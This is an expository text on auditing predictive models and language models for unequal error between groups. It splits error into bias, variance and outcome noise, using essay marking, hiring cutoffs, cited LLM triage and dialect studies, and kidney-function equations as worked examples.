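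To measure answer variance and the wording effect separately, the auditor needs several runs of each wording. Suppose three wordings give the 62-mark essay mean marks of 58, 61 and 64 over five runs each. The variance of these means is 9. Answer variance alone would produce 20/5 = 4 of that, which leaves 5 for the wording. The auditor then subtracts 9/3 = 3 from the squared bias. The wording effect is systematic and belongs with the bias if every pupil's essay goes through one fixed prompt, but pupils will experience it as variance if each teacher writes a different prompt.

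Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used this kind of correction to find out whether models' probability judgements contradict each other. For example, a model estimates how likely a claim is to be true. In separate conversations, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful or careless. The laws of probability fix how these numbers must fit together. Potash measured the gap between the direct estimate and the one built from the parts, in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 50%. Some items appeared in three wordings. With σ² for the average variance of the gap across wordings,

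**persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over the three wordings)² − σ²/3.**

Two of the seven models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap of 0.26 and similar rewording noise, 0.53 and 0.50, but the persistent gap was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Potash concludes that averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's. That may be right, but the 95% intervals for the persistent gap, 0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini, overlap a good deal. Potash's rewording noise also includes ordinary answer variance, because the estimate uses one gap per wording. A model whose estimates are perfectly consistent with each other can still be wrong, so an auditor of essay marks has to compare the mean answer with the human mark, as in step 4.

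### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of fixed language models to find out whether capable AI systems tend to fail consistently or erratically. They calculate bias and variance from repeated answers to each question, as above, and define error-incoherence as the share of the error that is variance:

**error-incoherence = sum of variances ÷ sum of errors,**

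with both sums taken over all questions. In the essay example it is 5/21, or 0.24, for group A and 20/21, or 0.95, for group B.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, with at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and ran each three times, so their variance comes partly from changes in the prompt. They assume there is no outcome noise, which is reasonable for exam questions with one right answer but not for essay marks.

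Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, and not only because hard questions take longer. When Hägele and colleagues split each question's answers at the median length, the longer half was much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Long reasoning may be a sign that the model is uncertain rather than the cause of the scatter. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a graduate-level science test and averaged them in batches of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the batch size, falling to about 3% of its original value in the largest batches, and the bias did not change.

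Hägele and colleagues compared questions rather than demographic groups, so their results don't show whether one group gets more erratic answers than another. An auditor can calculate error-incoherence for each group, but should report the amounts of bias and variance as well as the ratio. If the builders added 4 marks to every score in group A, its average squared error would fall from 21 to 5, but its error-incoherence would rise from 0.24 to 1 because only variance would be left.

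### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. This removes most or all of the answer variance, but it may not reduce the error. Suppose a model gives an essay 60 marks in 60% of runs and 70 in the rest, and the human mark is 65. The mean answer is 64, so the squared bias is 1, the answer variance is 24 and the average squared error is 25. If the model gives 60 every time at temperature zero, the variance is zero but the squared error is still 25, all of it from bias. If the human mark were 60, the error would fall from 40 to 0, and if it were 70, the error would rise from 60 to 100. Averaging many answers instead keeps the mean of 64 and leaves a squared error of 1 in the original case.

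Setting the temperature to zero therefore makes a mark repeatable, but not necessarily correct. If a pupil appeals a wrong mark and the same model marks the essay again, it will probably give the same wrong mark.

Sunkavalli (2026) found in *LLM Judges as Raters* that temperature doesn't affect most of the error in essay marking. Twelve models each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and at a temperature of 0.7. The average variance between repeats was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points. The harshest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked on average 189 points below the human scores. The square of that difference is about 35,700, or 19 times the average variance. Sunkavalli also ran 11 of the models at temperature zero, which changed their average marks by at most 9 points. The essays came without demographic data, so Sunkavalli could not compare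 groups of pupils.

A model's answers can still vary at temperature zero. Sunkavalli attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats to the temperature setting, depending on the model, so some models still changed their marks at zero. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), however, ran Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature zero on 499 emergency cases, and the urgency rating changed in only two. The auditor should therefore run a few repeats rather than assume that the answers are fixed.

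### Differences between groups of people

When a model treats a man and a woman differently in one run, the difference may be due to chance. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) accounts for this by asking each model the same question for 100 different personas, and then 100 times for a single persona. Only variation beyond that of the single persona counts as an effect of who is asking.

Running a model repeatedly can also reveal a gap that a single run would miss. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models a description of a patient with persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong changed only the stated age and gender, and ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often the models sent young patients to the emergency room.

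| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |

With Gemini, running each patient once would give both the same advice about three times in four. Setting the temperature to zero could distort the comparison further. If each model then gave its most common recommendation every time, GPT-5.4-mini would always send the man to emergency care and never the woman, while Gemini would send neither, hiding the gap in its advice. Gemini also gave the young woman the same advice in every run, so if she needed emergency care, every run was wrong.

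The gap disappeared for patients aged 65. The thirty runs repeated one set of symptoms rather than sampling thirty different patients, so these figures show what the models do with this case but are little evidence of how often the models would treat men and women differently in a real clinic.

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 100 multiple-choice questions in Standard American English and in African American English. They asked each version of a question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and measured inconsistency by entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as the answers vary more. From Standard to African American English, GPT-4 Turbo's entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. All seven models were less consistent in African American English, and their accuracy was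 9 to 14 percentage points lower.

These averages don't show how much of the accuracy gap a vote over repeated answers could remove because, as with retrained models, a vote helps only on questions where the most common answer is right. Some of the gap may also come from the translation, since a language model converted the questions into African American English, and only 93.7% kept their meaning when Zhou and colleagues converted them back. The models are now old, so the size of the gap is probably different in current ones, but the same study design can be used to measure it.

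*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), a more recent audit, found small differences between groups and larger ones between versions of the same case. Two language models rewrote 1,000 consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, each suggesting a writer of a certain age, education, social class and type of area. Three systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but the share awarded money differed by at most half a percentage point between groups. When the same system judged two style versions of one complaint, its decisions about money differed 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

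For one system, Priest also measured how much answers varied with repeated scoring, option order and a second paraphrase in the same style. Style effects that were consistent across both rewriting models made up an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular paraphrase, option order and randomness in the system's answers. Some of this instability may not be arbitrary, because two other language models judged that 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites had changed a fact that mattered. However, the instability persisted among rewrites that neither model had flagged. Complaints have no agreed correct remedy, so Priest's group gaps measure unequal treatment rather than bias in the statistical sense.

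Priest then tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the model made its decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the education gap by 94% and the social class gap by 87%, but decisions on individual complaints were no more stable than before.

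## Telling outcome noise from a fault in the model

A wide spread of errors in one group may come from outcome noise or from local bias, and neither retraining the model nor running it many times separates the two.

### Base rates and the spread of errors

In the Adult census data, about 30% of men and 10% of women earn over $50,000. Suppose a model's only feature is sex, and it gives every man a probability of 0.30 and every woman 0.10. The residual is −0.70 for a man who earns over $50,000 and +0.30 for a man who doesn't. These residuals average to zero, and their variance is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. For women, the variance is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. In general, if a share p of a group has the outcome, a constant prediction of p leaves a variance of p(1 − p).

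The variance for men is more than twice as large, but the model has no fault in either group. It is calibrated, and no other prediction from the same feature would have a lower squared error. The high variance for men, who make up two thirds of the data, is therefore not a failure to learn the group's features, which is how Debelak suggests interpreting high variance.

The random forest that Chen and colleagues trained on these data had Brier scores of 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women. Predicting each group's base rate for all its members would give 0.21 and 0.09, so using the features removed a little over a third of the squared error for men and about a third for women. The forest's gap between the groups is 0.07, smaller than the 0.12 gap that base rates alone would produce.

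A calibrated model may still have a fault. Suppose half of the men have degrees, and 50% of these men earn over $50,000, compared with 10% of the rest. A model that ignores education and predicts 0.30 for every man is still calibrated, and its residual variance is still 0.21. But if education is among the available features, outcome noise accounts for only 0.17, the average of the variances in the two groups (0.25 and 0.09). The other 0.04 is local bias, which a better model would remove. Pfohl and colleagues note that calibration is necessary for an optimal model but not sufficient.

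### Unequal and equal noise

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, even the best possible model has unequal expected errors. The error gap between groups is the sum of the gaps in noise, bias and variance. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so its error gap equals the noise gap. Closing that gap requires new information, or extra bias or variance.

In the census example, the noise gap is 0.12. To close it without new information, the builders would have to add 0.12 to the women's mean squared error. They could give every woman a probability of about 0.45 instead of 0.10, which adds a squared bias of 0.35², or about 0.12. Adding random numbers with a variance of 0.12 to the women's predictions would have the same effect. Neither change would improve the predictions for men.

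When two groups differ in outcome noise, equal squared errors are evidence of a fault in the model, because the group with less noise must be getting predictions with more bias or variance. Chen and colleagues think offsetting a difference in noise by adding bias or variance makes sense only if the current model is already close to the best possible model and nobody can measure further variables.

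If noise is the same for everyone, it adds the same amount to each group's squared error and cancels out of the gap between groups. Under zero-one loss it doesn't cancel, as in the earlier example with noise terms of 0.20 and 0.08. Equal noise is a strong assumption for yes-or-no outcomes, since their variance, p(1 − p), changes with p.

### Observing the outcome more than once

The most direct way to estimate outcome noise is to measure the outcome more than once. If two human graders independently mark each essay, half the average squared difference between their marks estimates the noise in a single mark. For example, if their marks on four essays differ by 4, 0, 6 and 2 points, the squared differences average 14, so the estimate is 7. This estimate covers only disagreement about the same essay. If the model uses only a few features, such as length and vocabulary, essays with identical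 features may also differ in quality, and the outcome noise is then larger than 7.

When the outcome is a class, several annotators can label each case. The share who choose class 1, called a soft label, estimates the probability η of that class. The best achievable error rate is the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all cases. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that estimating this rate from a limited number of annotators gives a value that is too low on average. If η is 0.7, the best achievable error is 0.3, but the expected estimate is 0 with one annotator, 0.21 with three and 0.25 with five. An auditor with three annotators for one group and five for another would therefore find a difference in noise even if the groups were equally noisy. The noise under squared loss, η(1 − η), is easier to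 estimate, because multiplying the estimate from m annotators by m/(m − 1) makes it correct on average.

The annotators also need to do the same task as whoever produced the recorded outcome. Ushio and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The original labels effectively describe the full-size pictures, but a later project had about 50 people label each shrunken image. These people disagreed so much that the estimated best achievable error for telling animals from vehicles was higher than a real model's 0.05% error rate. In an essay audit, graders unfamiliar with one group's dialect could similarly inflate the noise estimate for that group.

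Recorded outcomes can help correct such labels. Isotonic calibration sorts the cases by soft label, then finds the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the recorded outcomes in squared error. Ushio and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of the best achievable error approaches the true value as the number of cases grows, provided the soft labels rank the cases correctly. Without that condition, calibrated labels can still give a wrong estimate. If two equally common classes are perfectly distinguishable, a soft label of 0.5 for every case is calibrated, but the estimated error is 0.5 when the best achievable error is 0. An auditor should probably calibrate each group separately, since annotators may be overconfident about one group and not about another.

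### Using the outcomes of similar people

Whether a patient dies in hospital can be observed only once, so an auditor can estimate the noise from similar patients instead. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) pairs each person with a close neighbour and estimates the noise as half the average squared difference between their outcomes. If the neighbours' expected outcomes differ, the estimate counts that difference as noise too. Neighbours tend to be less alike in a small group, so an auditor may attribute some of the model's errors to noise.

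Chen and colleagues used three methods to estimate bounds on the best achievable error rate in the Adult data. The nearest-neighbour method predicts each person's class from the five most similar people, and its error rate is the upper bound. The lower bound is roughly half of that, because with unlimited data the method makes at most about twice as many mistakes as the best possible classifier. The other two methods use the Mahalanobis and Bhattacharyya distances, which measure how far apart the features of high and low earners are.

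| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |

The nearest-neighbour ranges for men and women don't overlap, and Chen and colleagues conclude that noise may contribute substantially to the error gap. The ranges put the best achievable error between 0.03 and 0.15 higher for men than for women. The measured gap in error rate was 0.085, so noise could account for anywhere from about a third of it to all of it.

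However, in both groups the Bhattacharyya upper bound is below the nearest-neighbour lower bound, so at least one of the two bounds must be wrong. The Mahalanobis bounds are of little use, because predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for only about 30% of men and 10% of women.

More recently, *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tested several kinds of estimator on artificial data with two classes and a known best achievable error. Nearest neighbours were by far the most accurate, but they needed at least 1,000 cases per class to bring the 95% range of their errors below 5 percentage points, and 2,500 per class when the data had only four features. The Adult data include roughly 1,100 women with high incomes, and Chen and colleagues used 105 features. Even a range of 5 points would be about half of the models' error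 rate for women.

### Why no estimate comes with a guarantee

The same data can be consistent with different amounts of outcome noise. Suppose no two people in a data set have the same features, and half of them have the outcome, in no visible pattern. Each outcome might be a coin toss, which would make the noise 0.25, or the features might determine every outcome through a rule too irregular to detect, which would make the noise zero.

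Devroye and colleagues prove a general version of this, building on an earlier result for error rates. Some estimates approach the true noise as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the data, but none is guaranteed to do so at a particular rate. For any method and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution for which the method's error repeatedly exceeds the level set by that rate as the sample grows.

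Devroye and colleagues show that if outcomes are bounded and expected outcomes change only gradually with the features, the error of their paired estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) with three or four features and n^(−2/d) for d of five or more, where d is the number of features. Halving this limit on the error takes 32 times as much data with ten features and about 6 × 10¹⁵ times as much with 105. The problem may be less severe in practice because real features often overlap in what they measure, but a noise estimate from a dataset with as many features as Adult still depends heavily on the assumption that expected outcomes change gradually.

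### Noise in the features

Errors in the features can create a gap between groups even if the errors are equally large for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear regression with unlimited data. In a version of the paper's example, the outcome equals a person's true skill, and the only feature is a test score equal to skill plus a random error with variance 1. Two thirds of people belong to group A, where skill has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The rest belong to group B, where skill has mean 4 and variance 1.

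Over the whole population, skill has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8/3. The slope of the regression is the variance of skill divided by the variance of the scores, which is (8/3) ÷ (8/3 + 1) = 8/11:

**prediction = 6/11 + (8/11) × score.**

Without test errors, the slope would be 1. Test errors flatten it, an effect called attenuation, which pulls predictions towards the overall mean of 2. The mean error is +0.27 in group A and −0.55 in group B, and the mean squared errors are 0.64 and 0.90. An auditor would find that the model underpredicts for group B, although the test is equally accurate for both groups and the outcomes contain no mistakes.

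Khani and Liang prove that the gap in mean error is proportional to the difference between the groups' means. In their formula, the gap in squared error depends on the groups' variances and, unless the groups are equally large, also on the difference in means. They attribute this gap mainly to the variances, but in this example the difference in means accounts for 0.22 of the total gap of 0.26. On real data, they found that feature noise widened the gaps in predictions of school grades and local crime rates, but not in predictions of law students' grades, where the groups had similar means and variances.

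More training data won't reduce the difference in mean error between the groups, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount. Better measurement would reduce it from 0.82 to 0.47 if everyone took the test twice and the model used the average score. Adding group membership as a feature would remove the mean errors and lower the mean squared errors to 0.34 and 0.52, but predictions for two equally skilled people from different groups would then differ by 1.8 on average. Khani and Liang prove that, in general, using group membership reduces the gap between groups but treats similar people differently.

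### When the recorded outcome is wrong

As with the arrest records, a mismeasured outcome can make a biased model look accurate. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose only half of the cases in group B, so the records show 10% for that group. A model that matches the records gives everyone in group A a risk of 0.20 and everyone in group B 0.10.

| | Group A | Group B, judged by the records | Group B, judged by the true outcomes |
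|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Mean squared error | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The model underestimates group B's risk by half, yet on the records it appears more accurate for that group. If the builders replaced it with a model that gave group B the correct risk of 0.20, the mean squared error on the records would rise from 0.09 to 0.10.

Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such an error from the recorded data without knowing how the mismeasurement arose. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a more thorough medical examination of a random sample from each group. The self-consistency score that Cooper and colleagues use wouldn't reveal it, because models trained on the same records would tend to agree on the risk of 0.10.

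### Comparing two models on the same group

If the records are sound but the noise is unknown, an auditor can put an upper limit on the noise by testing a second model on the same people. Under squared error, noise adds the same amount to both models' errors, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Suppose the deployed essay-scoring model has a mean squared error of 25 in group B and another model with the same features gets 16. Apart from sampling error, the noise is at most 16, so at least 9 of the 25 is not noise. The remaining 16 may still include faults that the two models share.

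If the builders can retrain both models, they can estimate each model's training variance. Chen and colleagues note that the builders can then work out the difference in bias without knowing the noise. For example, if the expected errors are 25 and 16 and the training variances are 10 and 3, the errors differ by 9. The second model's lower variance accounts for 7 of that, and the difference in average squared bias accounts for the other 2.

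Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to compare models with and without information on race and ethnicity. For nearly every group, adding this information improved predictions of who had public health insurance, so at least part of the original error was systematic. The improvements were smaller for predictions of who earned over $50,000.

They also reweighted the whole population to give it the same mix of features as one group. If the model's error in the reweighted population matches its error in the group, the mix of features explains why the group's error differs from the average. But a match doesn't show that the error is noise, because a model that predicts badly for people with certain features, whatever their group, can produce a match just as easily as the best possible model.

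A similar comparison can show whether a new variable is worth collecting. The builders measure it for a small sample and test models with and without it. They should also test candidate variables in combination, because testing them individually can mislead. In an example from Devroye and colleagues, three features used one at a time leave minimum squared errors of 0.69, 0.59 and 0.19. The two weakest together leave an error of 0.04, lower than the 0.16 left by the two strongest.

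## What bias and variance do to decisions made with the model

People often use a model's scores to decide whom to interview, treat or admit, usually by applying a cutoff. Bias and variance affect a group's chances of being selected in different ways. The effect of variance can reverse depending on whether the scores are raw measurements or calibrated predictions.

### A cutoff on raw scores

Suppose true quality is normally distributed in each of two groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An interviewer gives each candidate a score equal to true quality plus random noise, and the employer hires everyone who scores above 2. The noise averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

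The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 in group A and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 in group B. The cutoff therefore selects 7.9% of group A and 3.7% of group B, although only 2.3% of each group has a true quality above 2. Noise raises some weaker candidates' scores above the cutoff, and this happens more often in group A.

If both groups have the smaller noise, but bias lowers every score in one of them by 0.5, that group's hiring rate falls from 3.7% to 1.3%.

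| Noise and shift in the group | Share hired | Mean true quality of those hired | Chance of being hired with a true quality of 1 | Chance with a true quality of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 1, no shift | 7.9% | 1.32 | 16% | 69% |
| Noise 0.5, no shift | 3.7% | 1.96 | 2% | 84% |
| Noise 0.5, shift of −0.5 | 1.3% | 2.31 | 0.1% | 50% |

The downward shift lowers the chance of being hired for every candidate in the group. The larger noise raises that chance for weak candidates and lowers it for strong ones. As a result, the best people in group A are less likely to be hired than equally good people in group B, even though the employer hires group A at more than twice the rate of group B.

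Economists sometimes look for bias with Gary Becker's outcome test. Under this test, selection counts as biased against a group if the people selected from it turn out better than those selected from another group. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that among people exactly at the cutoff, this difference should equal the shift multiplied by the reliability of the scores, which is the share of score variance that comes from true quality. With a noise of 0.5, the reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so a shift of 0.5 produces a difference of 0.4.

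Unequal noise also produces a difference in true quality between groups at the same score. Candidates who score 2 have an expected true quality of 1.0 in group A and 1.6 in group B, even though the mean error is zero in both groups. An auditor who ran only the outcome test might conclude that the interviewer scores group B too low, and raise all of group B's scores. The auditor should first compare the mean and spread of the errors in each group.

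The effect of bias also depends on whether the employer uses a fixed cutoff or fills a fixed number of posts. If the interviewer scores everyone 0.5 too low, an employer with a cutoff of 2 hires fewer people from every group. An employer who takes the ten best scores still hires the same ten people because, as Arbuzov points out, shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

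### Quotas when the noise is unequal

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study this problem for an employer who doesn't know how noisy the scores are. In their model, true quality W has the same normal distribution in both groups, and the employer sees

**estimated quality = W + σ_G × ε,**

where ε is standard normal noise and σ_G depends on the group. The employer selects a share α of all candidates, taking the highest estimates regardless of group. If α is less than one half, this selects a larger share of the noisier group. If α is more than one half, it selects a smaller share, because noise then mostly pushes people below the cutoff. In the hiring example, a cutoff of −1 would admit 76% of group A and 81% of group B.

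They then ask what a quota does to the average quality of the people selected. Under a γ-rule, each group's selection rate must be at least γ times the other's. US hiring guidelines use a γ of 0.8, the "four-fifths rule", and a γ of 1 makes the rates equal. Emelianov and colleagues prove that for a large pool and any α other than one half,

**average quality with equal rates > average quality with a γ-rule below 1 ≥ average quality with no quota.**

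Here quotas raise the quality of those selected, although the usual objection is that they lower it. To see why in the hiring example, suppose the two groups are equally large and the employer hires 5.8% of all candidates with or without a quota.

| Selection rule | Cutoff in A / B | Share selected in A / B | Mean true quality of all selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 2.00 / 2.00 | 7.9% / 3.7% | 1.52 |
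| Equal rates | 2.23 / 1.76 | 5.8% / 5.8% | 1.60 |
| Highest expected quality | 2.53 / 1.58 | 3.7% / 7.9% | 1.63 |

At the common cutoff of 2, the last candidate hired from group A has an expected quality of 1.0, while a candidate just below the cutoff in group B has almost 1.6. Swapping them raises the average expected quality of the people hired. Further swaps keep raising it until expected quality is equal at the two groups' cutoffs, which happens only after group B's hiring rate has passed group A's. Equal hiring rates therefore give a better result than a common cutoff on the raw scores, but not the best one.

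The theorem makes the strong assumptions that both groups have the same distribution of true quality, that the scores have no mean error, and that the employer otherwise ignores group membership. Emelianov and colleagues relaxed the first assumption using the 2009 grades of 384,977 candidates for Indian engineering colleges. They treated the grades as true quality and added artificial noise, with more noise for women in most cases. When women's scores were much noisier than men's, equal selection rates raised the average quality of a small selection by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar, equal rates lowered it by about 2%, because more men had very high grades.

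Quotas that equalize shortlisting rates have less predictable effects. If the employer learns each shortlisted person's true quality before choosing, these quotas help when the shortlist has only slightly more people than there are posts. With a longer shortlist, they sometimes reduced average quality by up to 2% in the simulations, and they could also make the final selection rates more unequal.

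### Calibrated predictions reverse the result

Group A's raw scores have no mean error, but its high scores are usually too high and its low scores too low. A score of 2 corresponds to an expected quality of only 1. If the score is the only feature, group A's error variance of 1 is half local bias and half outcome noise. Group B's error variance of 0.25 is 0.05 local bias and 0.20 outcome noise.

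Calibrating the scores within each group removes the local bias. It multiplies each score by its group's reliability, 0.5 in group A and 0.8 in group B, which pulls the predictions towards the mean of 0. The squared error falls to 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, the lowest possible with this information. But group A's predictions now have a standard deviation of only 0.71, compared with 0.89 in group B. Few people in group A get a very high prediction, because the interviewer knows too little about them to justify one.

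At a cutoff of 1.5, the employer now selects 1.7% of group A and 4.7% of group B, although 6.7% of each group has a true quality above 1.5. The group with poorer information is selected more often than the other under raw scores and less often under calibrated predictions. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) describes the same pattern, in which expected quality for equal effort varies less among candidates whose scores are noisier.

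An auditor therefore can't tell from the spread of errors alone which group a cutoff favours. A model trained to minimise squared error will usually shrink its predictions when information is poor, which makes the second result more likely. But a single linear regression fitted to the scores without group membership shrinks both groups' scores by the same factor. The candidates stay in the same order, so an equivalent cutoff selects the same people as before, including too many from group A.

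Economists call the calibrated case statistical discrimination. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps described an employer who cannot observe productivity and combines a test score with the average for the applicant's group. The employer gives the individual's score less weight when the test is less reliable for that group. An employer can do this without disliking anyone or making any systematic mistake.

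Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) that unreliable tests alone do not lower a group's average pay. If a test is less reliable for group A and employers pay expected productivity, people in group A who score 2 are paid less than people in group B with the same score, but those who score −2 are paid more. The two groups' average pay is equal if their average productivity is equal. To explain a difference in average pay, Aigner and Cain added the assumption that employers dislike risk and therefore pay less when productivity is more uncertain.

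Their objection holds for pay that rises in proportion to expected productivity, but not for hiring with a high cutoff. Raising the predictions for group A's weak candidates from −2 to −1 doesn't help them, because they are still far below the cutoff, while the group's strong candidates lose the job. Emelianov and colleagues get the opposite result from a similar model of scores because the employer in that model doesn't know the noise levels and so can't adjust for them.

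### Individual and aggregate use

Someone who needs only a group's average can tolerate far more variance than someone who makes decisions about individuals. In the first essay-scoring example, the mean error is −4 marks in group A and 0 in group B, but the typical error for a single pupil, measured by the root mean square, is 5 in both.

Suppose an education authority wants the average mark of 100 pupils from one group, and the pupils' prediction errors vary independently around the group's mean error. The typical error of the predicted average is √(16 + 9/100), or about 4.0 marks, in group A and 5/√100 = 0.5 marks in group B. The model is good enough to report group B's average, though it is no better for individual pupils in B than in A.

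The errors are often not independent. If any two pupils' errors have a correlation of ρ, Arbuzov gives the variance of the average over n pupils as

**variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].**

Pupils at the same school might have correlated errors because they all studied the same topic. With σ = 5 and a correlation of 0.1 between pupils' errors, the typical error in the average for 100 pupils is 1.65 marks, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent, and adding more pupils cannot bring it below 1.58.

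Training variance is another source of shared error. The same deployed model marks all the pupils, so if its training sample happened to lower the predictions for the whole group, averaging over more pupils doesn't remove the error. In the earlier invented example, retraining could move a group's mean error between 0 and −4. An authority that uses the −4 version gets a group average that is 4 marks too low every year until someone retrains or corrects the model. A language model's answer variance usually affects the group average less, because separate runs vary independently and this variation averages out over many pupils.

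Independent noise cancels in the mean of a large group, but it still changes the share of people above a cutoff. If an authority in the hiring example counted how many people scored above 2, it would report 7.9% for group A and 3.7% for group B, even with a million people in each. The true figure is 2.3% in both.

### Kidney function

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it is expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with age and sex. A widely used equation from 2009, CKD-EPI, also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* traces this factor to a regression on the data used to develop the equation.

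Researchers judge these equations by bias, precision and accuracy. Bias is usually the median difference between estimated and measured GFR, and precision is the spread of those differences. Accuracy usually means P30, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. P30 depends on both bias and spread. If the true rate is 60, an equation with no mean error and a standard deviation of 13.5 has a P30 of about 82%, the same as one that overestimates by 6 on average with a standard deviation of 12.

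Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared several equations in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The validation data covered 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table gives median errors in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface, and underestimates are negative.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants |
|---|---|---|
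| 2009, with the race factor | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the race factor | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The 2021 equation increases the difference between the groups' median errors from 3.2 to 7.5. But the squares of its two median errors are nearly equal, at about 13 and 15, and P30 was at least 85% in both groups for every equation. An auditor who looked only at squared error or P30 could easily miss that the equation errs in opposite directions for the two groups.

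The direction of the bias affects how it can harm patients. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis or referral, and one that is too low can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug. US patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated GFR falls to 20. The old factor raised a Black patient's estimate from 20 to 23.2, so that patient could not yet start accumulating time.

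A joint task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that all US laboratories adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force relied mainly on the study by Inker and colleagues, but also considered practicality, consequences for care, and patients' interests. In 2023 the US transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old race factor had delayed. These changes dealt with systematic error and the use of race, but did little to reduce the scatter.

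*CYSTATIN C* reports that the European laboratory medicine federation kept the 2009 equation but dropped the race factor, partly because Europe has fewer Black patients. The 2009 equation is more accurate than its replacement for people who are not Black.

Other validations show how much the effect of a bias correction depends on the population. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* covers 266 Black patients in the UK. The 2009 equation with the race factor overestimated their GFR by 20.3 on average. Without the factor, the mean error was 6.7. The standard deviation of the errors fell only from 21.8 to 19.4, and P30 rose from 56% to 77%. The mean squared error fell from about 887 to 421, and almost four fifths of that drop came from the smaller mean error. Scatter makes up nearly 90% of the remaining mean squared error, so another constant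 adjustment would not help much.

But *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation* reached the opposite conclusion about the factor in a US cohort. Among Black participants with an estimated GFR below 45, the 2009 equation showed no bias, and removing the factor would have introduced bias. An earlier analysis of the same cohort had found that removing it improved accuracy, but it included only people whose measured GFR was below 45. Selecting people by a low outcome tends to pick those whose estimates are too high, and the same apparent overestimation appeared among non-Black participants. As with the spoken-English scores that Loukina and colleagues studied, comparing people with the same outcome and comparing people with the same prediction can lead to different conclusions.

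Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024) pooled validations of creatinine equations in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*. The equations underestimated GFR by an average of 2.1 in Black participants and 1.3 in others, but the results for Black participants ranged from an overestimate of 9.0 to an underestimate of 12.3. Some of the equations included race and others didn't, so their errors partly cancelled out in the average. A hospital can therefore learn little about its own equation from an average close to zero.

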